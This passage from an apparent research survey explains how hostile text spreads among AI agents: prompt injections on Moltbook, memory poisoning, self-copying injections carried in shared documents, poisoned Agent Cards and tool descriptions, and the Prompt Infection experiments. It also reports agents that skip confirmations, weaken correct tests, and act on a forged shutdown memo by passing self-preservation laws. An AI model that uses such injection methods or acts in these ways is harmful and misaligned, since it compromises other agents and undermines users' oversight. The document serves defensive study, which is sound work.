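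Opening a link is a small request, since agents that browse the web do it all the time. The team had no comparison group of posts with an ordinary link, so it's hard to tell how much the careful wording added. But a visit does put a page chosen by the post's author into the agent's context window, which gives an attacker a second chance to persuade it, with a longer text and no competing posts.

Zenity Labs also says that other agents republished variations of its posts. If so, some of the reach came from agents passing the message to each other rather than from many agents seeing the same post. But Zenity Labs gives only three examples and doesn't count the copies or the visits they produced, and Papadopoulos and colleagues failed when they tried to spread ideas on a simulated Moltbook.

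Zenity has a commercial reason to make such attacks look serious, but not all of its findings serve that interest. It found that Moltbook was much smaller and less lively than its reputation suggested, and it found no large-scale collaboration between agents.

### Hostile posts in the feed

Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Oslo research organisation Simula, examined 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first days in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. The 506 prompt injections that Tran cites come from this report and made up 2.6% of its sample.

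At that rate, if such posts were evenly mixed into the feed, a list of 15 would contain at least one about a third of the time, since 1 − 0.974^15 is 0.33. The posts actually came in clusters, so some lists would have held several, and more lists would have held none than even mixing would predict. Even so, an agent that checked every 30 minutes would almost certainly have read some within a day.

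The finding that one actor was behind most of the activity applies to two sets of texts much smaller than the 506 posts. A single account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for Moltbook's interface (61%) and 18 of the 21 texts that the researchers flagged as psychological manipulation (86%). The most prolific author of the 506 posts, a different account, wrote only 60 of them (12%), and nearly all of those were duplicates. Riegler said in a later Simula article, *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, that people had instructed these agents, which hadn't come up with the behaviour themselves.

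Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but their report counts only attempts and has no data on how many agents obeyed. The vote totals on hostile posts don't show this either, because Riegler and Gautam acknowledge that those totals may reflect real agents, vote manipulation or both.

Larger samples gave similar estimates of how common hostile content was. Jiang and colleagues had a language model sort posts into five levels, from safe to malicious, and it labelled 1.43% malicious. 10a Labs used a similar method on about five times as many posts and got 1.48%. It also had a security specialist review the posts flagged as malicious, which included attempts to steal passwords and to make agents install untrusted skills. The two results are not fully independent, because 10a Labs used several of the same category definitions almost word for word.

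10a Labs' headline figure is much higher, with 18.28% of posts classed as "harmful". The model classed most of these as manipulative, a category that covers emotional appeals and hostility towards humans as well as demands for obedience. The reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad.

Agents can't easily avoid hostile posts by choosing their submolts. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 93% of posts about technology were safe, compared with 40% of those about politics. But 10a Labs found malicious posts in everyday discussions of trading and automation, where an agent looking for practical help would go.

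Instructions are also a normal part of these discussions, which makes hostile ones harder to pick out. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4% of posts. This method doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless advice. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to posts with instructions than to posts without them, though most replies were neutral and endorsements outnumbered warnings overall. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes agents that recognised an attempt to steal cryptocurrency and explained it in the comments. Such warnings help only agents that open the comments, whereas the attack appears in the feed. Neither study could check whether any agent had carried out the instructions.

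### How many agents are reading?

Moltbook's registration figures greatly overstate its audience. Owners have an average of 88 accounts each, and Wiz found that a simple program could create accounts without limit. Riegler and Gautam described the accounts that never post as a "dormant botnet" that prompt injection could activate, but many of those accounts may have no agent to activate.

Counts of active agents are much lower. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports about 185,000, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports 175,036 up to March 29. Both are running totals, so they include agents that tried Moltbook once and never returned.

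| Measure | Number | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | about 1.5 million | late January | Wiz |
| Owners of those accounts | about 17,000 | late January | Wiz |
| Accounts that posted | about 39,500 | January 28 to February 13 | 10a Labs |
| Accounts seen since launch | 175,036 | up to March 29 | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| Accounts that posted | 3,479 | April 19 to May 3 | *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* |

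People also wrote some of the posts, or told their agents what to write. Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. The site later added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but 10a Labs reports that people can get past it.

Li tried to measure how much of the activity was human. He reasoned that an agent running on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person would prompt it at irregular times. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, he calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts (their standard deviation divided by their average). He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and left the rest unclassified. He also traced six kinds of viral content, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion, and found that none had clearly started with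 an autonomous agent.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on a strict schedule without posting every time. Moltbook's check-in file includes an instruction to post when the agent has something to share. An agent that posts at one in ten of its checks, at random, has a coefficient of variation of √(1 − 0.1), or 0.95, which is close to Li's threshold for human influence. An agent that posts at random would score below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three out of four checks.

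Li's best supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown after the database leak. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand, and nearly 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown had irregular timing, far above the usual share. This shows that irregular accounts tend to have attentive owners, but not that those owners write the posts. Li also checked his classification against promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles, and found no significant link with either.

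An influence campaign depends more on which agents read the feed than on which ones post to it. An agent whose owner dictates all its posts may still read the feed on its own schedule, with access to the owner's files. A program that only publishes spam can't be persuaded, however many accounts it uses.

Moltbook was still running in late summer 2026. By early June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents but labeled only 206,839 of them human-verified. Its active population appears to have shrunk a great deal. Only 3,479 accounts posted in the 15 days from April 19, fewer than a tenth of the number 10a Labs counted over a similar period after launch. The most active tenth of these accounts wrote 78.1% of the posts.

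The limit of one post every 30 minutes appears to hold for most accounts, but not all. At that rate, an account would write 720 posts in 15 days, and 99% of accounts that posted wrote 714 or fewer. The busiest wrote 6,384, or one every 3.4 minutes. Fewer posts arrive than in February, so each one stays in view longer, but it is uncertain how many agents are left to see it. The public data doesn't show agents that read without posting, and only Meta has the server records that would show how many still check the feed.

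## How do shared memory and files keep a message alive?

A post on Moltbook can drop off the list of new posts within seconds. But if an agent makes a note of it, the claim can return in that agent's sessions for months, even after a moderator deletes the post. Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for planting text in an agent's stored data so that it affects later sessions, which requires the attacker to reach the agent only once.

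### From reading to remembering

Suppose the freelance designer's agent is researching printing firms, and one web page falsely claims that a local firm has closed. The agent saves a note saying so. Three weeks later, the designer asks for quotes from nearby printers. The software finds the note and adds it to the context window, and the agent leaves that firm off the list without opening the false page again.

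*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a note into six stages: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and forget. Most of the researchers work for MemTensor, a company in Shanghai.

Text can enter an agent's memory when the user asks it to remember something, when the software summarises each conversation, when the agent takes notes on a web page, or when another agent shares a record. Web pages are the easiest route for an outsider because they require no access to the agent.

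The software may compress a stored record, merge it with others or delete it. Merging can strengthen a false claim, because a general lesson drawn from several notes may rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative. Rules that keep the most frequently used records can also preserve a hostile one while discarding useful ones.

Some files load at every session. The software finds other records by searching, often by similarity. In a similarity search, it converts each record and the new task into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the closest matches. A record therefore tends to return when a task resembles it, so an attacker can word a record to resemble the tasks they want it to reach.

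The agent then acts on what the software retrieves. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent used and in what order. The record can also spread from one agent to another through a shared store, or from one person's notes to a whole organisation's.

It is hard to make agents forget a message because they write new records based on old ones. In another study that the survey cites, agents learned new skills from earlier ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

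*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, expresses the basic cycle in two formulas:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

After each session, the agent's memory is updated using a record of what happened. Before the next session starts, the system searches that memory using the user's request and puts the result in the context window. An attacker who changes what a tool returns in one session changes only that session's record, but the memory can carry the effect into every later session.

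### Three chances to fail

A planted record has no effect unless the agent stores it, the software later retrieves it, and the agent uses it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it completes all three steps. The stored text can differ in wording from the original as long as it keeps the relevant meaning.

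If the three steps have success rates of 60%, 30% and 40%, the whole attack succeeds 7.2% of the time. A test that starts with the record already in the context window would report 40%. *Hidden in Memory*, a 2026 paper by Pulipaka and colleagues, studies documents that make an assistant store a false memory about its user. It measures storage and later use separately, and Lin and colleagues similarly warn that the rate for later use alone isn't the rate for the whole attack.

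The last step, getting an agent to act on a false record, can be the hardest. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora and Menon, an attacking model learned to plant records that looked credible and ranked high in searches. The agent under attack, which could look up the true value with a reliable tool, often retrieved the false record but still gave the correct answer. That is encouraging for facts an agent can check, but much of what agents keep in memory, such as a user's preferences, has no outside source to check against.

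### Private notes, team stores, documents and instruction files

How far a stored message can travel depends on who else reads the store.

| Store | Who can add text | How text reaches the context window | Who reads it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it notes down | Loaded whole or found by search | The same agent |
| Team memory | Every agent on the team | Usually found by search | Every agent on the team |
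| Shared document store | Staff, their agents and sometimes outsiders | Found by search, or opened at a user's request | Any agent with access |
| Instruction files | The user, and the agent if it has permission | Loaded at every session | Every agent that uses the file |

Private memory limits the damage best, because a false note there affects only one agent until that agent writes something for others. In a team memory, one agent's false note can reach many others at once.

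A document store is usually much larger, but its size gives little protection against an attacker who can tailor a hostile file's text to the search. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded over 80% of the time even though fewer than 0.1% of the records were hostile. The attacks exploited the way the search represents meaning, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary persuasive writing.

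Agents load instruction files without searching for them, and models tend to give the text priority because it is part of the system prompt. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos et al.) compares success rates for different types of file.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of memory-poisoning attacks and found that agents designed to write to and retrieve from memory more aggressively were easier to exploit. This is a problem for developers, because an agent that rarely saves or looks up anything gains little from having a memory. Dash and colleagues also found that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks.

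### How a record loses its provenance

Provenance is a record of where a piece of text came from and who passed it on. The designer's agent read a claim on a stranger's website, but wrote in its note only that the firm had closed. Summaries are meant to be short, so the source is easy to leave out.

Expressions of doubt can disappear in the same way. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less, which suggests that the original wording had contributed to that reliance.

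An agent can trust a note without a source more than the page the note came from. When the agent first read the page, it could see that the text came from an unfamiliar website. When the agent later retrieves the note, it finds it among its own records, written in its own style, next to true facts about the designer and without any warning to be careful.

Repetition can also make a false claim more convincing. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies simulated agents that have private memories and publish articles on a shared, searchable web. An honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can write an article supporting it, which another agent may find in a search. A reader who finds the claim in two places may take them for independent sources when one is a copy of the other.

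In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering". His example is MemoryTrap, a way of compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through a weakness that Cisco disclosed and that has since been fixed. The attacker's influence reached Claude Code's persistent memory and other text that the agent trusts as instructions, so it could affect later work. According to Habler, a poisoned memory can spread to other sessions, other users and subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. MemoryTrap shows that a widely used product was vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not that anyone exploited the weakness outside Cisco's research.

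Records can mislead agents even without an attacker. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026), which is unrelated to Cisco's case, compared six advanced models with and without memories of earlier harmless sessions. In some sessions, users had asked the agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores. Agents that remembered these requests later skipped confirmation and checks on simulated high-stakes tasks, both in coding and in everyday life. In other sessions, agents had properly repaired outdated software tests. Their notes from those sessions later led them to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards.

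The request lost its scope, meaning the situation it applied to. Lampinen traces the failures both to notes that generalised too far and to agents that applied a note too widely. Better record-keeping can't prevent every such failure, because an agent can misapply even an accurate note.

### One false record and ten agents

Suppose ten agents share a store, and someone plants one false record in it on Monday morning. Each agent does five tasks a day, five days a week, and the search returns the record in 2% of tasks. The chance that a given agent comes across it at least once in k tasks is

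1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

Over the 25 tasks in a week, each agent has about a 40% chance of seeing the record at least once, so on average 10 × 0.40, or 4, of the ten agents see it. That average rises to 6.4 after two weeks and 8.7 after four. The chance that none of the ten sees the record in the first week is only 0.6%. Exposure keeps growing because every task gives the stored record another chance to be seen, unlike a post in a busy feed, which gets one brief chance to reach each agent.

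Fewer agents act on the record than see it. If agents act on the record one out of every five times they retrieve it, the chance per task falls to 0.4%, and about one agent acts on it in the first week.

Suppose an agent writes its own conclusion, which repeats the false claim, into the store on Friday evening. If each version turns up independently in 2% of tasks, the expected number of agents exposed by the end of the second week rises from 6.4 to 7.8. If someone deletes the original over the weekend but misses the copy, the expected number is still 6.4, the same as if the original had stayed in the store and never been copied.

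Real searches are less random than this. A false record about invoices will come up in most tasks about invoices and almost never in others. If four of the ten agents handle invoices, all four may see it on the first day and the other six may never see it. The expected number of agents exposed after a week is the same as before, but they are exposed sooner, and the number then stops growing.

### Documents that carry a message between strangers' assistants

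A message can also spread through files between agents that share no memory. People ask their assistants to read reports and draft new ones, then send the drafts to colleagues whose own assistants read them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge and other organisations, tested whether hostile text could spread this way.

The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that had its own private memory and files. The assistants couldn't message each other and acted only when their users asked them to read, write or edit something. The groups covered customer support, software engineering, healthcare operations, household matters, social gatherings and personal productivity. Each simulation lasted 10 to 20 time steps.

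Every assistant ran on OpenClaw with its default memory file. At the start, the only hostile text was in one document. It combined a payload with instructions to remember it and pass it on. Payloads ranged from recording a false note that the user preferred Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software chosen by the attacker. The researchers developed the instructions on separate practice groups, then tested them unchanged on new people, documents and payloads.

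In the main experiments, an affected assistant also sent each document it wrote to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the hostile text and returned the document. The assistant's memory had to hold only the payload and a short instruction to use the service.

Another language model checked the assistants' memories and documents for the payload. The researchers ran all 36 groups twice with each of four models. They counted the step from the original document to its first reader as hop 1, so the table's count starts one step earlier than it would if only steps between agents counted as hops.

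| Model | Assistants that stored the payload | Runs in which the original document affected at least one assistant | Runs that reached a second assistant in the chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

An assistant that read an affected document usually stored the payload, from 69% of the time for Luna to every time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the loss came earlier, when affected assistants wrote new documents and left the payload out. They included it 69% of the time overall, and about half as often with Luna and Kimi. Clean assistants therefore came across fewer affected documents.

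The researchers also estimated how often a chain that had got so far would go one hop further. If that chance is a constant p, and S(1) is the share of runs in which the original document affects anyone, the share that reaches hop h is

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

The estimates of p were 0.71 for Luna, 0.84 for Kimi, 0.93 for GPT-OSS and 0.98 for DeepSeek. At Luna's rate, about half the surviving chains stop every two hops. DeepSeek's estimate is much less certain than it looks because only four of its 69 analysed runs had chains known to have stopped. In the other 65, the chain might have continued if the simulation had lasted longer or contained more assistants.

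### What happens in larger groups, and without the attacker's service

Each model also ran in three groups of 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps, with three hostile documents at the start. The text reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna, 77–97% with Kimi and 90–100% with the other two models. The longest chains had eight hops.

Stored documents kept some of these outbreaks going for a long time. In one DeepSeek run, a single document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Together with the assistants they went on to affect, they made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. Other chains stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed when an assistant opened an old file. Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't have ended such an outbreak, because the next affected document it opened could bring the text back.

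Just over half of the affected assistants did not pass the text on, and the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its run.

These totals depend partly on how the researchers built the groups. They arranged the large groups so that 65% to 80% of assistants were within three hops of a starting point, and so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily. A real company might have many more staff who never exchange files.

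The attacker's service also contributed greatly to the spread. The researchers tested a version without it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a different model from the four in the table. The original document affected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, and the chain reached a second assistant in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. These figures use a stricter count than the table, including only assistants that stored both the payload and enough instructions to pass it on. Even so, the decline shows how much text is lost when assistants must do all the copying.

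In this version, chains reached a second assistant in half of the healthcare runs but only a tenth of the personal productivity runs. The researchers attribute this to healthcare staff handing over structured briefings, which carry the text well, while personal tasks are more conversational.

Finding instructions that worked took between 109 and 4,002 test runs, depending on the model, with Luna needing the most. The team gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of chains were reaching a second assistant. The team didn't test the strongest assistants available. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore shows that ordinary documents can carry hostile text through several capable models, but not how much this would cost against the best ones.

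### Effects that appear days later

A test that checks an agent straight after an attack can miss a stored message. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a colleague of the University of Calgary's Hadis Karimipour describes their study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The two researchers followed each agent's behaviour over time instead of recording only whether the attack eventually worked.

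There were four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of the interaction, and slow drift and backdoor triggers could escape evaluations that looked at one step at a time. In the article's analogy, an employee's notebook contains a false entry saying that a certain person's requests already have approval, and nothing happens until that person asks for something. Because the attacks were simulated, the study is better evidence that a delay can hide an attack than of how often this happens to deployed agents.

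A simulation by Emergence AI, a New York startup, included one such delay among agents that shared a town for about two weeks. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the company created eight virtual towns with ten agents each. The towns started from identical conditions on June 29, 2026. Seven towns each ran on a different model, and the eighth used a mix of models. The agents had over 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting, running code and transferring money. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on the simulation platform, says its long runs are meant to show whether an attack spreads and how the population recovers.

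Emergence AI attacked the towns in three ways, using the agents' inboxes and the town noticeboard for the messages:

- From day 4, agents received phishing messages in three waves. An anonymous message linked to a hostile page offering free money, a similar message appeared to come from a neighbour, and a final one contained the harmful instructions in its own text.
- On day 10, a forged memo from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI, including the town.
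- On day 13, a search tool appeared that let any agent read the others' private diaries and notes. The researchers said openly that it came from a break-in, to see what the agents would do with it.

According to Inc. Russia, most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, but the Grok town died out on day 4 when its agents ran out of energy. Only seven towns lasted long enough to face the phishing. The often-repeated summary, 80 agents for 16 days, is therefore not quite accurate.

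In all seven, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Some still interacted with the hostile content, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the hostile link again. Techno-Science points out that anyone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

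A loss of provenance could explain why the agent returned, though the published accounts don't establish this. An agent can judge a link dangerous when it first reads the message, but a note that records the link as technical information may leave out that judgement.

In every town, some agents acted on the forged memo before anyone checked it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law on preserving its legacy, and it adopted further constitutional changes over the next five days. In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a rebuttal after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. Claude's town took two days to issue a public rebuttal, and by then its agents had already written a good deal about the invented threat.

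Emergence AI ran each town only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The company also built the towns to expose weaknesses. The memo is weaker evidence about memory than the revisited link, because noticeboards and conversations could have kept the story going by themselves.

### Stores that expire or that someone reviews

Many organisations delete old records or have someone check them, and the main experiments here give little idea of how much that would help. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenClaw did not screen what assistants wrote into memory. In the ten-agent example, deleting every record after one day would cut the expected number of agents exposed from four to one, as would having a reviewer remove the false record on Monday evening.

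*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested a policy on what an agent may save, combined with a filter on what it retrieves. Together, they greatly reduced the success of the paper's own poisoning attack and kept the agent useful. Habler also recommends giving memories expiry dates and recording where they came from.

Expiry works less well if agents keep rewriting what they read, because each new note or document can restart the expiry period. Lin and colleagues cite work on attacks that use later memory updates to renew themselves. A reviewer who finds a note saying that a printing firm has closed also can't tell whether it came from the firm or from a stranger's website unless the memory store kept the source.

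## How do agents pass a message to one another?

A note in a shared store has no effect until an agent's software looks it up. When agents write to each other directly, the sender chooses who reads the text and when. An agent can send another agent a private message, as on Moltbook, or post on a message board that any agent with access can read. It can also delegate part of its task to a sub-agent and receive a report.

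A sub-agent usually starts with a fresh context window. Its assignment from the main agent appears where a user's request would appear in a chatbot, so the model tends to give it the same priority. The main agent later reads the sub-agent's report but not the web pages behind it. This keeps long pages out of the main agent's context window and gives some protection, because an adversarial string that depends on its exact wording is unlikely to survive a summary. A false claim is more likely to survive because summaries are meant to preserve claims.

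### Agent Cards and tasks

A developer who builds several agents to work together can use any message format, but agents from different companies need a common one. The main candidate is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (Bhagwat, 2026) reports that Google released it on April 9, 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* cites Linux Foundation figures showing that more than 150 organizations now back the protocol, up from about 50 at launch. An organization can back the protocol without using it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many agents exchange messages this way.

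An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a short file at a standard address on its website. According to API Evangelist (2026), which has built a public catalogue of these cards, they contain the agent's identity, capabilities and skills, the address for sending it work, and the way to authenticate. Another agent's software downloads the card and sends a Message, which can hold text, files, links or structured data. The work is a Task with an ID, a current state and a history. When the remote agent finishes, it returns an Artifact, such as a report. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes everything else in the protocol as transport detail.

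The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls agents "potentially opaque" because they can work together without seeing each other's internals, so companies can cooperate without revealing their prompts or data. But an agent that receives an answer can't inspect how the other agent arrived at it.

The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* explains that an agent can fetch another agent's card from a website it already knows or look for one in a curated registry. According to a draft on agent discovery at the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, this search can happen before or during a task. During a task, the model may choose a collaborator that no person has reviewed, and the wording of the cards can affect its choice.

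### Tool descriptions and skills that many agents load

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A program called a server provides the tools, such as a calendar search or a currency converter. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The software adds these to the context window so the model can choose a tool. When the model outputs a request to use one, the software sends the request to the server and adds the result to the context window.

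The tool's developer can therefore write text that the model reads before using the tool. An Agent Card creates a similar opportunity, since a valid card must list at least one skill, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. A draft IETF guideline (2025) advises writers of internet standards to point out the risk of prompt injection wherever agents may read a protocol's fields directly, and names both protocols as ways this can happen.

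Refusing instructions from outsiders is a poor defence against messages in tool descriptions and skills, because both are supposed to guide the model and the user or developer chose to install them. A tool description covers when and how to use the tool, and a skill is almost entirely instructions. The model has to follow the useful guidance while noticing any part that goes beyond the purpose of the tool or skill.

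A registry lets the author of a skill reach many agents at once. Suppose 5,000 agents load the same skill at the start of every session. If the skill's author changes one line and the agents update automatically, all 5,000 read the new line the next time they start. On Moltbook on January 31, a new post reached about 2% of agents that checked every half hour, so it would have needed an audience of 250,000 such agents to get as many readers. A skill also doesn't compete with newer posts for attention. However, a registry's operator can inspect entries before publication or remove bad ones later. An agent's owner can also refuse automatic updates, but that doesn't help if the first version was already malicious.

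Agents may soon also use catalogues to choose these tools and collaborators. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, describes a draft standard that lets a website list its Model Context Protocol servers and Agent2Agent agents in one file. The file is meant to help an agent decide which to use and whether it is safe to connect. If many agents rely on the same catalogue, whoever can edit its entries can influence which tools and collaborators they all choose.

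### One request through three agents

Suppose the freelance designer asks her assistant to find a printer for 500 brochures. The assistant sends the job through Agent2Agent to another company's purchasing agent, which starts a research sub-agent to check three local firms. The sub-agent finds a forum post, written by a rival firm, that falsely claims one of the three, Northgate, takes deposits and never delivers.

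| Reader | What it reads | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Research sub-agent | A post accusing Northgate of keeping a deposit | An unknown forum user |
| Purchasing agent | A report that Northgate has had delivery complaints | The sub-agent it assigned to check the firms |
| Designer's assistant | A list that ranks Northgate last for reliability | A purchasing service that its owner uses |

When the sub-agent passes the claim to the purchasing agent, the claim gains the credibility of a trusted colleague's report. The sub-agent could see that the accusation came from a stranger, but the purchasing agent sees the result of research it ordered, in which one post has become "complaints". The assistant then receives a ranked list in place of the accusation, so it no longer has a specific claim to check.

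Each agent has done roughly what its developer wanted. An agent that repeated all of the other agents' research would gain nothing by delegating, so some trust is necessary. The purchasing agent could ask for the source of every negative claim, which would expose the forum post in this case. But the sub-agent might supply only a summary of that source, and in a longer chain every agent would have to pass the sources along.

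An injected instruction can gain credibility in the same way. If the post had contained a command and the sub-agent had copied it into its report, the purchasing agent would have received the command from an agent working for it. A model trained to be suspicious of web pages may still trust other agents.

### Who sent it, and whether it is true

Every security check in the Northgate example could succeed. The assistant could verify the purchasing company's card, log in with the right credentials and use an encrypted connection that stops anyone altering the list in transit. These checks confirm that the list came from the purchasing agent, but not that Northgate is unreliable or that the advice is safe to follow, because the purchasing agent had already taken in the false claim when it wrote the list.

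Authentication helps when an attacker pretends to be someone else. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fake card imitates a trusted one but changes the address where the client sends its work. Version 0.3 of the protocol added a field for cryptographic signatures. A client can detect the changed address if it checks the signature and knows whose to expect.

A signature is less useful against context poisoning, in which a card's descriptions contain injected instructions. The card's real publisher may have written these instructions, or an attacker may have planted them before the publisher signed. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* warns that such a card could compromise agents further down the chain if the software doesn't check its inputs well enough. The foundation advises treating every card as untrusted input. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol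 1.0 at the Gateway*, adds that a card doesn't determine whether an agent should have access, so operators still have to choose which cards to trust and which remote agents their own agents can reach.

### *Prompt Infection*

In an early experiment, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed how an instruction could travel along a chain of agents. The researchers simulated applications in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and passed its output to others with roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. Only the first agent read the hostile document. The researchers tested whether the document could still control the last agent, whose answer went to the user.

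The researchers wrote 120 user requests and combined them with attacks that spread scams, malware links or manipulated content, giving 360 pairs. An attack succeeded if the last agent produced the harmful output and hid the text that had caused it. In a separate test of data theft, at least three agents had to cooperate. One read the document, another retrieved private records, and a third wrote code to send them out. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

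One version of the hostile text included an instruction to copy itself into the next message. The other had no such instruction and told the first agent only to pass on a command. Lee and Tiwari tested both versions with two ways of sharing messages:

- With global messaging, every agent saw the complete message history. The self-copying text succeeded about 14% more often than the other version on GPT-4o and about three times as often on GPT-3.5, leaving aside data theft. In data theft with more than three agents, the simpler version did about 8% better, perhaps because copying the text added work to an already complicated task.
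- With local messaging, agents saw only part of the history, from the agents before them. The self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often than with global messaging, because a single agent that left it out broke the chain. The version without copying rarely got past two agents.

Local messaging makes long chains harder for an attacker to control because every agent along the way must pass the text on or obey it. If each of five agents does so 90% of the time, and these chances are independent, the attack still reaches the end 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. With global messaging, the last agent can read the text in the shared history even if an agent in the middle ignored it.

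GPT-4o, the more capable model, wasn't consistently safer than GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o was more likely to have ignored them, while GPT-3.5 was more likely to have made an error or done nothing. But once GPT-4o accepted the hostile text, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the harmful task more reliably.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the hostile text, which had to spread through conversation. The agents' software retrieved three memories at a time, partly according to how important a model had rated them. When the text also manipulated that rating, it reached all ten agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns and all 50 in the largest after about 11. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number affected can at most double each time, so reaching 50 would take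 at least six turns. When the text didn't manipulate the rating, it died out after about three turns. Its spread therefore depended on a weakness in the memory system as well as on the agents' tendency to repeat it.

### Labelling messages from other agents

The researchers then tested a defence they called LLM Tagging, which put the sending agent's name in front of each reply so the next agent could tell that the text came from another agent rather than the user. This reduced the attacks' success by only 5%. Agents usually still obeyed the message when its sender was labelled, which supports the distinction between authenticating a message and establishing that it is true.

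Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's instructions cut the attack success rate to 3%, while repeating the user's instructions around the other agents' replies instead cut it to 16%. Combining tagging with marking, in which the software inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's, stopped every attack.

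That last result may not hold up. Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted them to it. They wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledged that automated methods might get past tagging too.

### What has changed since 2024

Current models are harder to fool than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so an ordinary hostile document would usually fail at the first agent. A carefully developed one can still spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, hostile text spread between assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, but only after thousands of test runs to find wording that worked.

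On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its red-teaming model, which attacks other models to find their weaknesses, had found self-replicating injections in simulated tool environments. Lee and Tiwari had written the copying instruction for their experiment themselves. OpenAI's finding is evidence that an automated attacker can discover self-replicating text, but a simulation can't establish how far that text would spread among deployed agents with different owners, tools and permissions.

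Agents often receive each other's work as the output of a tool. In the training environments OpenAI described in July for GPT-Red, the attacking model may control the output of a simulated tool, or part of a file, a web page or an email. A prompt injection that gets an agent to repeat it could reach any other agent that reads the first agent's output.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

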